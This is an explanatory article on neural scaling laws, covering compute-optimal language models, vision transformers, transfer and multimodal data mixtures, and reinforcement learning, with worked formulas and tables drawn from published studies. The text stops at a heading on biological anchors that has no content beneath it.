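# Scaling laws beyond language pretraining: vision, transfer, reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts

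## What a scaling law is, and how image models follow one

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a machine-learning model's performance to its size, the amount of training data or the computation used to train it. Researchers train a series of small models, record how well each performs, and fit a curve to the results. The curve is usually a power law, y = a·x^b, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The exponent b sets how fast performance changes with scale, and the coefficient a sets the starting level.

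Joel Hestness and colleagues published scaling curves in 2017 for machine translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. The laws that later guided the largest training runs came from language models. To apply these laws to image classifiers, researchers had to change both the measure of performance and the shape of the curve.

### The law for language models

Four quantities appear in nearly every such law. Parameters, written N, are the adjustable numbers inside a model. D is the amount of training data, which for text means tokens (words or pieces of words) and for vision usually means images. Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in training, counted in FLOPs. The loss, L, is the average error of the model's predictions on held-out data. Language researchers use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the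 token that really came next, and lower is better. (Game-playing agents, which have a score to win and no next token to predict, need another measure.)

Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted an influential early law of this kind in 2020, on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters:

L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

Here N_c, D_c and the two exponents are fitted constants. The formula has no minimum loss above zero, so it predicts that loss approaches zero as model and data grow. Kaplan's group concluded that a tenfold increase in compute should go mostly into a bigger model, with 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens.

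Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and proposed a simpler sum, now the standard form:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which remains at any scale. For text, it should correspond to the unpredictability of language. The second term is the loss added by limited model size, and the third is the loss added by limited training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the fitted values as A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34, β ≈ 0.28 and E ≈ 1.69.

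DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives a size penalty of 0.05 and a data penalty of 0.25. Hoffmann's group used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This raises the size penalty to 0.08 but lowers the data penalty to 0.16, so the predicted loss falls from 2.00 to 1.94.

The best split of a budget follows from the formula. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND, and a fixed budget leaves D = C/(6N). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out the steps. Substituting for D gives

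L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises. The minimum lies where the two slopes cancel:

α·A·N^(−α−1) = β·B·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1)

Collecting the powers of N leaves N^(α+β) proportional to C^β. The best model size therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and the best amount of data as C^(α/(α+β)). With the values above, the exponents are 0.45 and 0.55, so with ten times the compute, the best model is about 2.8 times larger and is trained on about 3.5 times the data. (Hoffmann's group printed 0.46 and 0.54; the difference comes from rounding in α and β.) The compute-optimal frontier is the best performance reachable at each compute budget, over all choices of N and D.

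Hoffmann and colleagues also found the optimum without assuming a formula for the loss. They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6×10^18 to 3×10^21 FLOPs, and trained models of many sizes at each one, giving smaller models more tokens. At each budget, they fitted a parabola to the final losses to find the model size with the lowest loss. A power law fitted to these nine optimal sizes as a function of compute had an exponent of 0.49. Most later work uses this equal-compute method, often called IsoFLOP.

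They attributed their disagreement with Kaplan mainly to the learning-rate schedule, which makes training steps smaller over the course of a run. Kaplan's group used the same schedule length for every run and measured losses partway through, which made short training look worse than it is.

### Why a good fit is not enough

Researchers use scaling laws mainly to predict a model's performance before it is trained, to divide a budget, and to compare methods across scales, since a ranking at one size may reverse at another. All three uses depend on extrapolation, and a curve that fits the existing points well can still extrapolate badly.

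In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) trained one image model on up to 500 million examples and fitted its error with a power law plus a constant floor. Exponents from −0.24 to −0.40 fitted almost equally well, because the floor and the coefficient could shift to compensate. The best fit was −0.24, but −0.40 better predicted the results when they continued to between one and two billion examples. With ten times the data, an exponent of −0.24 leaves 58% of the error above the floor, while −0.40 leaves 40%.

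A correct prediction at a scale outside the fitted range is stronger evidence for a scaling law than a good fit within that range, because nobody could have tuned the constants to match the result. Chinchilla provided such a test. The largest model used in the fit had about 16 billion parameters, and the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla then beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, as the law implied. But Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues could not recover the published constants when they repeated the curve fit, according to *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 scaling papers. Another replication attributed Chinchilla's disagreement with Kaplan to differences in learning-rate warmup and decay, other training settings, and which parameters each group counted.

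Papers often omit such details. Li and colleagues found that only 28 of the 51 papers described the curve fitting and only 19 provided analysis code. Most papers that gave the number of data points used fewer than 50.

### Vision transformers and the double-saturating law

Tom Henighan and colleagues extended scaling laws to generative models of images and video in 2020. These models predict a picture piece by piece, as a language model predicts text, so the same cross-entropy loss applies, including its irreducible part. Image classifiers are a harder case because developers usually train them on one large labelled dataset and then use them for other tasks. Researchers therefore need to measure how well the network transfers.

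Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues at Google measured this in *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021). A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. They trained ViTs of five million to two billion parameters on one million to three billion images. Most of the images came from JFT-3B, a private Google collection with noisy, semi-automatic labels. Training compute ranged from under one to over 10,000 TPUv3 core-days, where a core-day is one core of Google's third-generation AI chip running for a day.

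They then tested each network in two ways on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes. In the 10-shot test, they froze the network and fitted a linear classifier on ten labelled images per class. In the other test, they fine-tuned the whole network on ImageNet's training set. Both tests measure the error rate, the share of test images that the model labels wrongly.

The lowest error rate achieved at each level of compute followed a plain power law, E = a·C^(−b), over more than two orders of magnitude of compute. (Here E is the error rate, not the irreducible loss as before.) Below and above that range, the results deviated from this law, and fitting each deviation required its own constant.

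At the high end the largest models fell behind the line. Their error was shrinking towards some value above zero, so the formula gains a floor, c, which plays the part of irreducible loss:

E = a·C^(−b) + c

At the low end the smallest models did better than the line predicts. A power law grows without limit as compute approaches zero, but an error rate cannot exceed 100%, and even a model that always names the commonest class gets some answers right. Zhai and colleagues handled this by shifting the compute axis by a constant d:

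E = a·(C + d)^(−b) + c

Zhai's group called the result a double-saturating power law. Henighan's group had seen no bend at the low end. Zhai's group suggested that the smallest generative models may already have been too large to show it, or that cross-entropy may level off only at much worse performance than error rate does.

For the 10-shot test, Zhai and colleagues fitted E = 0.12 + 0.63·(C + 0.52)^(−0.32), where C is compute in core-days. Evaluating the formula at a few values of C shows what the constants 0.12 and 0.52 do.

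| Compute (core-days) | Power-law term alone, 0.63·C^(−0.32) | Full law |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 132% | 85% |
| 1 | 63% | 67% |
| 10 | 30% | 42% |
| 100 | 14% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 15% |

Ten times the compute cuts the reducible part of the error roughly in half. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 core-days lowers the total error by only four percentage points, because most of the remaining error is the 12% floor, which more compute doesn't reduce.

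The constants d and c are less reliable than the middle of the curve. At zero compute, the 10-shot law gives an error of 90%, whereas blind guessing among 1,000 classes would give 99.9%. The fine-tuning law, E = 0.09 + 0.26·(C + 0.01)^(−0.35), gives an impossible 139%. So d improves the fit over the measured range but doesn't describe a real untrained model. The floor, c, is also doubtful. The group's largest model, ViT-G/14, reached 90.45% accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning, a record in 2021. A later ViT with four billion parameters reached 90.9%, an error of 9.1%, which is very close to the 9% that the law reaches only with infinite compute. The floor may depend more on that study's data and training recipe than on ImageNet.

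The same form also fit the public ImageNet-21k collection, with one to 13 million images, but with quite different constants. The exponent was 0.61 and the floor was 24%.

### Bottlenecks of size and data

The frontier describes only the best run at each budget. Runs that fell short of it show what happens when one ingredient is scarce. In a ViT's name the letters give its size and the number gives the patch width in pixels, so Ti/16 is "tiny" (5.5 million parameters), B/16 "base" (86 million) and L/16 "large" (303 million). The lowest 10-shot errors that Zhai and colleagues list for each, over all training lengths, are these:

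| Model | 30 million images | 300 million | 1 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ti/16 | 48.4% | 48.1% | 47.8% | 47.9% |
| B/16 | 28.6% | 23.7% | 23.3% | 23.2% |
| L/16 | 27.8% | 20.5% | 19.0% | 18.5% |

Extra images did not improve Ti/16, which lacked the capacity to use them. L/16's error got no lower than about 27% on the smallest collection but reached 19% on the larger ones. On 30 million images, L/16's error was lowest after 400,000 steps, then rose with further training to 32.8% by four million.

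Larger models also learned more from each image. Ti/16 had to process nearly 100 times as many images as L/16 to match its 10-shot quality, and about 20 times as many to match it after fine-tuning. Zhai and colleagues concluded that, given enough data, it is better to train a larger model for fewer steps. But by the operation counts in the same paper, L/16 needs about 49 times as much compute per image as Ti/16. It therefore used about half as much compute as Ti/16 to reach the same 10-shot quality, but more than twice as much to reach the same quality after fine-tuning. The larger model is preferable mainly because it can reach lower error rates than a tiny model ever can.

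### Shape, and choosing the right yardstick

Kaplan's group had found that a language model's proportions hardly affect its loss, so a single number, N, could stand for size. Alabdulmohsin, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Getting ViT in Shape*, showed that proportions do matter for the transfer quality of vision transformers. They considered depth (the number of layers), width (the size of the internal representation) and the size of the MLP, the block inside each layer that processes every patch separately. For each dimension x and compute t they fitted

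error = α·x^(−a) + (β·x^b + ξ)·t^(−c) + ε

A larger x improves the first term but worsens the second when compute is limited. The best value of x grows as t^(c/(a+b)). The exponents were about 0.6 for the MLP, 0.45 for depth and 0.22 for width, so the MLP should grow fastest and width slowest.

To find them, the group started from one large model and shrank one dimension at a time. This took 115 experiments, compared with the more than 400 that Hoffmann's group needed to optimise parameter count alone. The result, SoViT-400m/14, matched ViT-g/14, a model 2.5 times larger, across a range of benchmarks at equal training compute. For small models, the best shape for classification was not the best for captioning and answering questions about images.

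All of this work judged models by downstream error, and one result already suggested that pretraining loss would have been misleading. Zhai and colleagues had found that a strong penalty on the final layer's weights made a ViT worse at its pretraining task but better at transfer.

*TESSERA v2* (Ball, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well pretraining loss predicts usefulness in satellite models. The group pretrained 395 models to turn a year of radar and optical readings at one location into a compact description, and scored each on 15 practical tasks. The pretraining objective rewards matching outputs for two partial views of the same location. Its loss had almost no relation to the downstream score (a correlation of −0.18), and choosing models by loss took two to five times as much compute to reach the same quality as choosing them by score. The group therefore fitted its scaling law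 to the downstream score, using encoders of up to 278 million parameters, and then trained models of 0.5, 1 and 2 billion. All three landed on the predicted curve, which is stronger evidence for the law than the original fit alone. The group doesn't claim a universal law for satellite models, and a loss that directly measures prediction of the data may track usefulness better than theirs did.

Even so, the result makes studies that measure only loss harder to interpret. In *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models*, Wickrema, Mace and colleagues (2025) trained models on over a quadrillion pixels of satellite imagery. Training on more images kept lowering the loss. Growing the model from 86 million to 1.8 billion parameters barely helped, but the loss alone doesn't show whether the larger models were more useful.

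Researchers continue to use error-rate laws to compare methods. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) fits ImageNet error for models trained on paired images and text, and still allows for saturation at small compute.

### Laws for models without an image encoder

Most models that take both pictures and text use a separate network, called an image encoder, to convert the picture into a form the language model can use. The encoder is usually a pretrained ViT. An encoder-free model feeds the raw image patches straight into the main network. Since 2025, three groups have fitted scaling laws to find out whether the encoder is worth including, and they disagree.

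Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models from scratch and found no inherent advantage for the encoder. Loss fell as C^(−0.049), where C is training compute, with or without an encoder, and the encoder-free designs did slightly better at small sizes. The best encoder-free model size grew as C^0.526, compared with C^0.46 for Chinchilla, but the paper's resampling test gave the first exponent a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the two may not differ. The fitted law also predicted the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model, which was outside the range used to fit it, to within about 0.6% on average.

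Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, compared encoder-free models with ones that used a pretrained encoder, fitting separate scaling curves for text and multimodal data. The two designs were nearly identical on text. On multimodal data, the encoder-free models were worse throughout the measured range and needed about 1.6 times the compute at the largest budget, but their loss was falling faster. If both curves continue, the encoder-free models would catch up at about 6×10^21 FLOPs, or 1.2×10^22 if each model trains on five times the optimal amount of data. Removing the encoder also raised the exponent for the optimal model size from 0.464 to 0.570, presumably because the main network must also learn to process images.

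Two months later, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, found no sign that encoder-free models were catching up. They trained every component from scratch on the same data and counted the compute used in all stages of training. Encoder-free models needed about three times as much compute to match models with encoders on questions about images, at every size from 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters. They attribute the 2025 result to a learning rate that may have been too low for the encoder and to a loss averaged over text and image data, which hid the encoder-free models' deficit in vision.

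Brown's group used compute budgets of up to 2.9×10^22 FLOPs, well past the crossover that Chen and colleagues had predicted. This is evidence against the prediction but doesn't refute it, because Brown's group trained its models on far more data than is compute-optimal, which delays the crossover according to Chen's analysis. Brown's group also enlarged the encoder along with the rest of the model when comparing sizes, whereas Chen's group kept it at a fixed size. Fixing the encoder's size would by itself let encoder-free models narrow the gap.

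Brown and colleagues found that an image encoder trained from scratch alongside the language model did as well as a pretrained one for the same total compute. The encoder also does not have to be a separate network. The same 0.4 billion parameters worked equally well inside the first eight layers of the main network, provided that only image patches used them. Adding them to the whole network, for both text and images, did not improve performance on image questions. These last two models have the same number of parameters, N, so a scaling law that measures size by N alone cannot distinguish them.

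## When training on one kind of data helps or hurts another

Developers often have little data of the kind they care about and plenty of another kind. They can train on the plentiful data first and the scarce data afterwards (pretraining, then fine-tuning), or mix both in a single run. Either way, the scaling law needs a new term for how training on one kind of data affects the loss on the other.

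### Effective data transferred

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the value of pretraining in units of data. They trained some language models from scratch, meaning from random weights, on Python code alone. They pretrained others on ordinary text, or on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages, and then fine-tuned them on Python. Model size and the amount of Python each varied over four orders of magnitude.

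Suppose a pretrained model is fine-tuned on D_F characters of Python. A model of the same size trained from scratch would need more Python to reach the same loss, and the extra amount is the effective data transferred, D_T. For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters, D_T was roughly 1,000 times D_F.

When Python was scarce, D_T followed a power law in both the fine-tuning data and the number of parameters, N:

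D_T = k·D_F^α·N^β

| Pretraining data | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.9×10^4 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half non-Python code | 2.1×10^5 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

For a billion-parameter model pretrained on text, N^0.38 is about 2,630. If the model is fine-tuned on one million characters of Python, D_F^0.18 is about 12, so D_T is 19,000 × 12 × 2,630, or about 6×10^8 characters. Pretraining is then worth 600 times D_F. With 100 million characters of Python, D_T rises to 1.4×10^9, but that is only 14 times D_F. Pretraining on the half-code mix would be worth 2,100 times D_F in the first case and 32 times in the second.

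The law holds only when D_F is at most a tenth of D(N), the amount of Python that brings a model of size N within 1% of the loss it would reach with unlimited Python. Hernandez and colleagues don't report D(N) for a billion-parameter model, but they treat 300 million characters as scarce when they compare training compute, so the law should apply to both examples. The fit is also approximate. For the 40-million-parameter model above, the formula gives a ratio of about 470, half the ratio they read from the curves.

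With text pretraining, β is about twice α, so making the model ten times larger helps about as much as using 100 times as much fine-tuning data. Models trained from scratch on a small, fixed amount of Python stopped improving as they grew, while pretrained models of the same sizes kept getting better.

Stray Python in the pretraining text might have explained the result. Before any fine-tuning, the larger text-pretrained models predicted Python about as well as if 0.3% of their text had been Python. To test this explanation, Hernandez and colleagues deliberately added that much Python to the pretraining text. If stray Python had accounted for the whole result, the effective data should have doubled, but it rose 4.5-fold. They concluded that most of the benefit came from text.

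### Ossification

Pretraining can also hurt performance. When trained on more than 100 million characters of Python, models with one million parameters did better from scratch than after pretraining. The small pretrained models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times D(N). Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, meaning that the pretrained weights are a bad starting point from which the model has trouble recovering.

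In these cases D_T is negative. The power law can't produce a negative number, which is one reason it fails outside the low-data range. The group had taken its training settings from language models trained from scratch, and suggested that better tuning might fix the problem or that it might not occur in large models. The experiments tested only one target, Python, so they could not show whether other pairs of datasets follow a power law.

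### Later tests on other targets

The 2021 law also leaves out the amount of pretraining. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, took a public 2.8-billion-parameter language model that had been saved at 15 points during pretraining, and fine-tuned the saved copies on five datasets, in 750 runs. Barnett fitted the loss directly:

L = (A·p^(−α) + G)·f^(−β) + E

Here p is the number of pretraining steps, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, E is the irreducible loss and G is the "transfer gap". However long pretraining lasts, a loss of G·f^(−β) remains that only fine-tuning data can reduce. The exponents differ from those in the 2021 law.

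The gap was 2.57 for an invented encyclopedia of fictional people, 1.31 for a statistics textbook, 0.60 for company emails, 0.55 for a cat's genome and 0.17 for mathematics papers. For the encyclopedia, the pretraining term A·p^(−α) had shrunk to about 0.05 by the last checkpoint, so further pretraining on the same data would have helped very little.

The small gap for the genome is surprising, since DNA looks nothing like English. Barnett attributes it to the genome's high irreducible loss of 2.68, which means that the sequence has little structure for any model to learn, so a model gains little from fine-tuning. G therefore reflects how much there is to learn as well as how closely two datasets are related. The study used only one model size and fine-tuning sets of just 10 to 1,100 tokens.

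Pretraining can also change how much data is best for a given amount of compute. In *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition*, Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues (2026) trained small models to classify jets, the sprays of particles that come out of high-energy collisions. For models trained from scratch, the best amount of data grew as C^0.48, where C is compute. Pretraining on jets from ordinary quarks and gluons gave nearly the same exponent, 0.47. Adding simulated jets from hypothetical heavy particles to the pretraining data raised it to 0.78, so ten times the compute called for about six times the data instead of three. The added jets were more varied and more like those in the target task, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

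Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, asked how far a lower pretraining loss carries over to new medical tasks. They pretrained more than 120 models on up to 2.3 million heart recordings, then froze each model and fitted a linear classifier to its outputs on other datasets. They subtracted the irreducible loss from both losses and fitted

excess loss on the new task ≈ K·(excess pretraining loss)^κ

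κ averaged about 0.13 for models that learned from diagnostic labels. For models that learned from unlabelled recordings, it averaged 0.27 with a convolutional network and 0.47 with a transformer. Halving the excess pretraining loss removes about 9% of the excess loss on the new task when κ is 0.13, and 28% when κ is 0.47. Convolutional networks still generally had the lowest loss on new tasks, except at large sizes, so a high κ doesn't guarantee the best model.

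Li and colleagues interpret a small exponent κ as weak transfer, whereas Hernandez's group interprets a small α as a sign that two datasets are close. Both interpretations can hold because the exponents apply to different quantities. When κ is small, progress in pretraining barely improves performance on the new task, while a small α means that the value of pretraining, whether large or small, barely depends on the amount of fine-tuning data.

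The size of the benefit also depends on k. Adding code to the pretraining text halved α but raised k elevenfold, and transfer improved because of the larger k. With k held fixed, a smaller α would mean less transfer. Two pretraining mixtures are also weak evidence that α measures closeness in general.

### Competition and synergy

The natural way to test whether two kinds of data help or hurt each other is to compare a model trained on both with separate models trained on each. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, made this comparison using more than 250 training runs, with models of 8 million to 30 billion parameters. They used seven modalities: text, code, images, images with captions, speech, speech with transcripts, and molecules written as strings of symbols. They converted all the data to tokens so that one model could learn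 any combination with a single loss.

When the Chinchilla law was first fitted to each modality alone, the exponent for model size ranged from 0.37 for code and molecules to 0.12 for captioned images. At these exponents, making the model ten times larger removes 57% of the loss due to limited model size for code, but only about a quarter of it for captioned images.

They then trained on seven pairs of modalities, with half the tokens from each, and fitted

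L(N, D_i, D_j) = [L(N, D_i) + L(N, D_j)]/2 − C_ij + A_ij/N^(α_ij) + B_ij/(D_i + D_j)^(β_ij)

The bracket gives the average loss of two separate models. C_ij is the largest reduction in loss possible from information the modalities share. The terms with A_ij and B_ij are the added loss from training one model on both, and they shrink as the model and the data grow.

Joint training beats the average of the separate models when

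C_ij > A_ij/N^(α_ij) + B_ij/(D_i + D_j)^(β_ij)

This is synergy. If the right-hand side is larger, the modalities compete, and where the sides are equal the model is at the "competition barrier". Many combinations of N and total data D lie on the barrier. The cheapest one minimises compute, 6ND. Setting the derivatives to zero (and dropping the subscripts) gives α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β, and combining this with the barrier equation gives

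N = [A(α+β)/(βC)]^(1/α) and D = [B(α+β)/(αC)]^(1/β)

These predictions are sensitive to C because the exponents are small. If α were 0.2, overestimating C by 10% would make the predicted model size 38% too small.

For speech and text, the fitted constants imply that crossing the barrier from competition to synergy with the least compute takes 28.35 billion parameters and 45.12 billion tokens. The largest models in the fit had only 6.7 billion parameters. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens of speech and text, and it crossed the barrier. They plotted the average loss of the separate models divided by the loss of the joint model. This ratio should be above 1 when there is synergy, but the plot's caption gives it as below 1, apparently by mistake.

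A correct prediction at more than four times the fitted size is good evidence, but it comes from only one pair and one large run. Part of the result also follows from the form of the formula. If C is positive, the penalties must eventually fall below it, so every such pair becomes synergistic at some scale.

Training curves support the idea that modalities compete for capacity. In one 2.7-billion-parameter run on speech and text, progress on speech stalled for about 15,000 steps. These stalls were rarer in larger models.

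### Unequal mixtures and effects that differ by direction

The 2023 law predicts only an average loss, so it can't show whether speech improved at the expense of text. An averaged loss caused a similar problem in the dispute over image encoders. The law also assumes equal shares of fresh data, but developers usually have far more text than any other kind of data.

How much one kind of medical scan helps a model learn another can depend on the direction of transfer. In *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging*, Lee, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models to reconstruct hidden parts of scans and estimated how much a scan of one kind was worth relative to a scan of another. An abdominal CT scan was worth 0.56 of an abdominal MRI scan to a model learning MRI, while an MRI scan was worth 0.42 of a CT scan to a model learning CT. A CT scan was worth only 0.04 of a head and neck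 PET scan to a model learning PET. Their law adds up these contributions, and it predicted losses at twice the largest fitted budget to within 1.2%. But it restricts each value to between 0 and 1, so it cannot represent one kind of scan interfering with learning another.

Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, allowed for interference. They ran 268 experiments on text, images and audio, with mixture-of-experts models of 457 million to 8.3 billion total parameters and up to 150 billion tokens. Each modality m has its own loss:

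L_m = E_m + A_m/(N_eff)^(α_m) + B_m/(D_eff)^(β_m)

This is the Chinchilla law with effective values in place of N and D. If h_m is the modality's share of the training tokens, then

N_eff = N·exp[c_m·(1 − h_m)]

D_eff = U_m·φ_m(r)·exp[Σ v_(k→m)·h_k]

A negative c_m means other data takes up capacity that modality m could have used. U_m is the number of unique tokens, and φ_m(r) is the value of r passes over those tokens. The sum runs over the other modalities, and v_(k→m) is positive if modality k helps m and negative if k interferes with m.

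| Effect of | On text | On images | On audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | – | −0.583 | −0.102 |
| Images | −0.558 | – | −0.795 |
| Audio | +0.146 | +0.130 | – |

Making images 20% of the tokens multiplies the effective text data by exp(−0.558 × 0.2), a loss of about 11%, and reduces the effective audio data by about 15%. The two positive values for audio are unreliable because they varied by more than their own size when the group refitted the law on part of the data. The group therefore treats audio as having no clear effect on text or images.

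Competition for capacity was also strongest for audio. When a modality supplies a tenth of the tokens, the model's effective size for that modality is 66% of its actual size for text, 47% for images and 19% for audio.

The evidence for these capacity effects is stronger than the evidence for the v coefficients in the table. Removing the capacity effects from the law raised its typical error by 38%. Removing all the v coefficients left the typical error unchanged and raised the worst error only from 2.2% to 2.6%. The effect on loss can also be small. For example, losing 11% of the effective text raises the data term of the text loss by about 4%.

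The coefficient for text's effect on images also combines opposite results. The image test set includes captions, and the group refitted the law separately for predicting captions from images (understanding) and images from captions (generation). Text helped understanding (a coefficient of +0.400) and hurt generation (−0.716). This is unsurprising because captions are text, but it means the sign of an interaction depends on which tokens the loss includes.

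### Repeating scarce images and audio

A developer who is short of images or audio can train on the same examples several times. Khandelwal and colleagues modelled the value of r passes as

φ(r) = 1 + R·[1 − exp(−(r − 1)/R)]

The first pass counts in full, and all later passes together can never be worth more than R fresh ones. The fitted R was 1.00 for images and 1.76 for audio, which gives each further pass this value relative to fresh data:

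| Pass | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 63% | 76% |
| Third | 23% | 43% |
| Fourth | 9% | 24% |
| Fifth | 3% | 14% |

In the experiments, five passes over five billion image tokens did no better than one pass over 15 billion unique tokens, and often did worse. Earlier work found that models can train on the same text about four times with little loss in performance. The difference may come partly from the architecture, since mixture-of-experts models also overfit repeated text more than ordinary models do.

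A third pass over audio data still has 43% of the value of fresh data, so the group's conclusion that more than two passes yield negligible benefits is too strong for audio, though roughly right for images. In the group's own example, the best mixture for a 120-billion-parameter model repeats the available audio 5.3 times.

### How well the newer law predicts

Khandelwal's group tested the law on three runs that they had not used to fit it. One trained a 12.6-billion-parameter model from scratch on 200 billion tokens, nearly all text. The other two continued training an 8.3-billion-parameter text model on new mixtures. Eight of the nine predicted losses were within 2.6% of the measured ones.

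These percentages make the law look more accurate than it is, because most of each loss is irreducible. In the from-scratch run, the law overestimated the total text loss by 2.5%, but it overestimated the reducible part by about 12%.

The law's largest prediction error, 6.7%, was for the text loss of a model that switched from pure text to a mixture with only 20% text. That loss jumped at the switch and had not settled by the end of the run. The law depends on how many tokens of each kind a model has seen but not on their order, so it cannot represent forgetting.

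The newer results agree with those of 2023 that modalities compete in models of moderate size and that this interference shrinks with scale. They neither confirm nor refute the synergy between speech and text reported in 2023, because Khandelwal's largest model had less than half the 28 billion parameters at which the older law predicts the switch from competition to synergy. Khandelwal's law has no counterpart to C_ij, so where its coefficients are negative, interference fades towards zero but never becomes a benefit. Khandelwal's group argues that with unlimited data and capacity for one modality, training on others should not improve the model's performance on it. That seems right for speech and text from unrelated sources, in which case the synergy may occur over some range of scales and then disappear.

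## Reinforcement learning, where the score does not improve smoothly

In reinforcement learning, a model called an agent acts in an environment, such as a game, and receives rewards that depend on what it does. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward. Researchers usually measure an agent's performance by its average score.

StarPilot shows why average score is a poor measure to use in a scaling law. StarPilot is a side-scrolling shooter from Procgen, a set of video games with automatically generated levels. The agent gets one point for each enemy it destroys and ten for finishing the level. It must learn to aim and dodge before it averages 5 or 10 points, but getting from there to 15 or 20 takes little extra skill. The score rises unevenly with compute because of how the game awards points.

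### Compute as the measure of performance

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, replaced the score with the compute needed to reach it. They trained a family of models that differed in size but were trained in the same way. An agent's intrinsic performance, I, is the least compute with which any model in the family reaches the same average score. Suppose a large model reaches 15 points after 10^16 FLOPs, but the most efficient model in the family, a smaller one, needs only 4×10^15. The large model's intrinsic performance is then 4×10^15 FLOPs.

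On the compute-optimal frontier, intrinsic performance equals compute by definition, however the game awards points. The experiments can then show how far other combinations of model size and training fall short of the frontier. Hilton and colleagues found that, after an initial period of training, all their environments approximately followed

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

Here N is the number of parameters, E is the number of environment interactions (steps the agent takes), and the rest are fitted constants. Like the Chinchilla law, this law has one penalty for a small model and one for little training, but it has no irreducible term.

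The best model size follows in the same way as for the Chinchilla law. Training compute is proportional to N·E, so with suitable units C = NE. The best N makes the right-hand side as small as possible, so substituting E = C/N and setting the derivative to zero gives

α_N·(N_c/N)^(α_N) = α_E·(E_c·N/C)^(α_E)

Collecting the powers of N leaves N^(α_N+α_E) proportional to C^(α_E), so

N ∝ C^(1/(1+α_N/α_E))

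Because I must equal C on the frontier, α_N and α_E determine β through 1/β = 1/α_N + 1/α_E. In StarPilot's easy mode, α_N was 0.318 and α_E was 0.604, so the optimal model size grows as C^0.65. With ten times the compute, the best model is about 4.5 times as large and trains on 2.2 times as many interactions.

### What the experiments found

The group used three Procgen environments (CoinRun, StarPilot and FruitBot), each in an easy and a hard mode. They also used a one-against-one version of the battle game Dota 2 and a toy task in which the agent earns a point for correctly naming a handwritten digit from MNIST.

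| Environment | Interactions per run | Exponent for best model size |
|---|---|---|
| Procgen | 200 million | 0.40–0.65 |
| Dota 2 | 13.6–82.6 billion | about 0.76 |
| MNIST | 34 million | 0.66–0.80 |

The Chinchilla exponent for language is about 0.5, but the group warned against taking their own values literally. They measured performance partway through long runs, as Kaplan's group had, instead of training separately for each budget. Some of their larger models also did not reach the frontier, and learning curves in reinforcement learning are noisy. They thought the exponent might be near 0.5 everywhere if measured carefully enough, but considered their results inconclusive.

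Running the environment also takes compute. If each step takes as much compute as running a model with N_e parameters, total compute is proportional to (N + N_e)·E. The exponent for the best model size is unchanged once N is much larger than N_e. A model that uses much less compute than its environment is efficient only for very small compute budgets.

### Horizon length

An action may earn its reward much later. The horizon length, h, is roughly the number of steps over which the training algorithm counts later rewards toward an action. In the MNIST task, each reward depends only on the current digit, so increasing h counts more rewards that the answer did not affect. This adds noise to training without changing the task.

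Hilton and colleagues showed that the variance of this noise is proportional to h + 1/h − 2, which is zero when h is 1 and almost a straight line for large h. Cancelling noise takes a number of samples proportional to its variance, so

samples needed ≈ a + b·h

where a and b depend on the model's size and the target accuracy. The group varied h from 1 to 256 and counted the interactions needed to reach 99% accuracy. The counts lay close to a straight line, though less so for short horizons and large models.

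Once b·h is much larger than a, doubling the horizon h doubles the training needed at every model size. This changes the coefficient of the law for the best model size, but not its exponent. The measured exponent fell from 0.80 at h = 1 to 0.66 at h = 256, but the larger models had not trained long enough at long horizons, so the lower values are probably underestimates.

Coefficients also differ greatly between environments. Dota 2 and MNIST with h = 1 have similar exponents, but compute-optimal training for a model of the same size is about 2,000 times longer on Dota 2. Hilton's group suggested that Dota 2's longer horizon explains much of this difference. The MNIST experiment makes that plausible but can't establish it, because Dota 2 also requires exploration and its rewards depend on earlier actions.

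### The link to biological anchors

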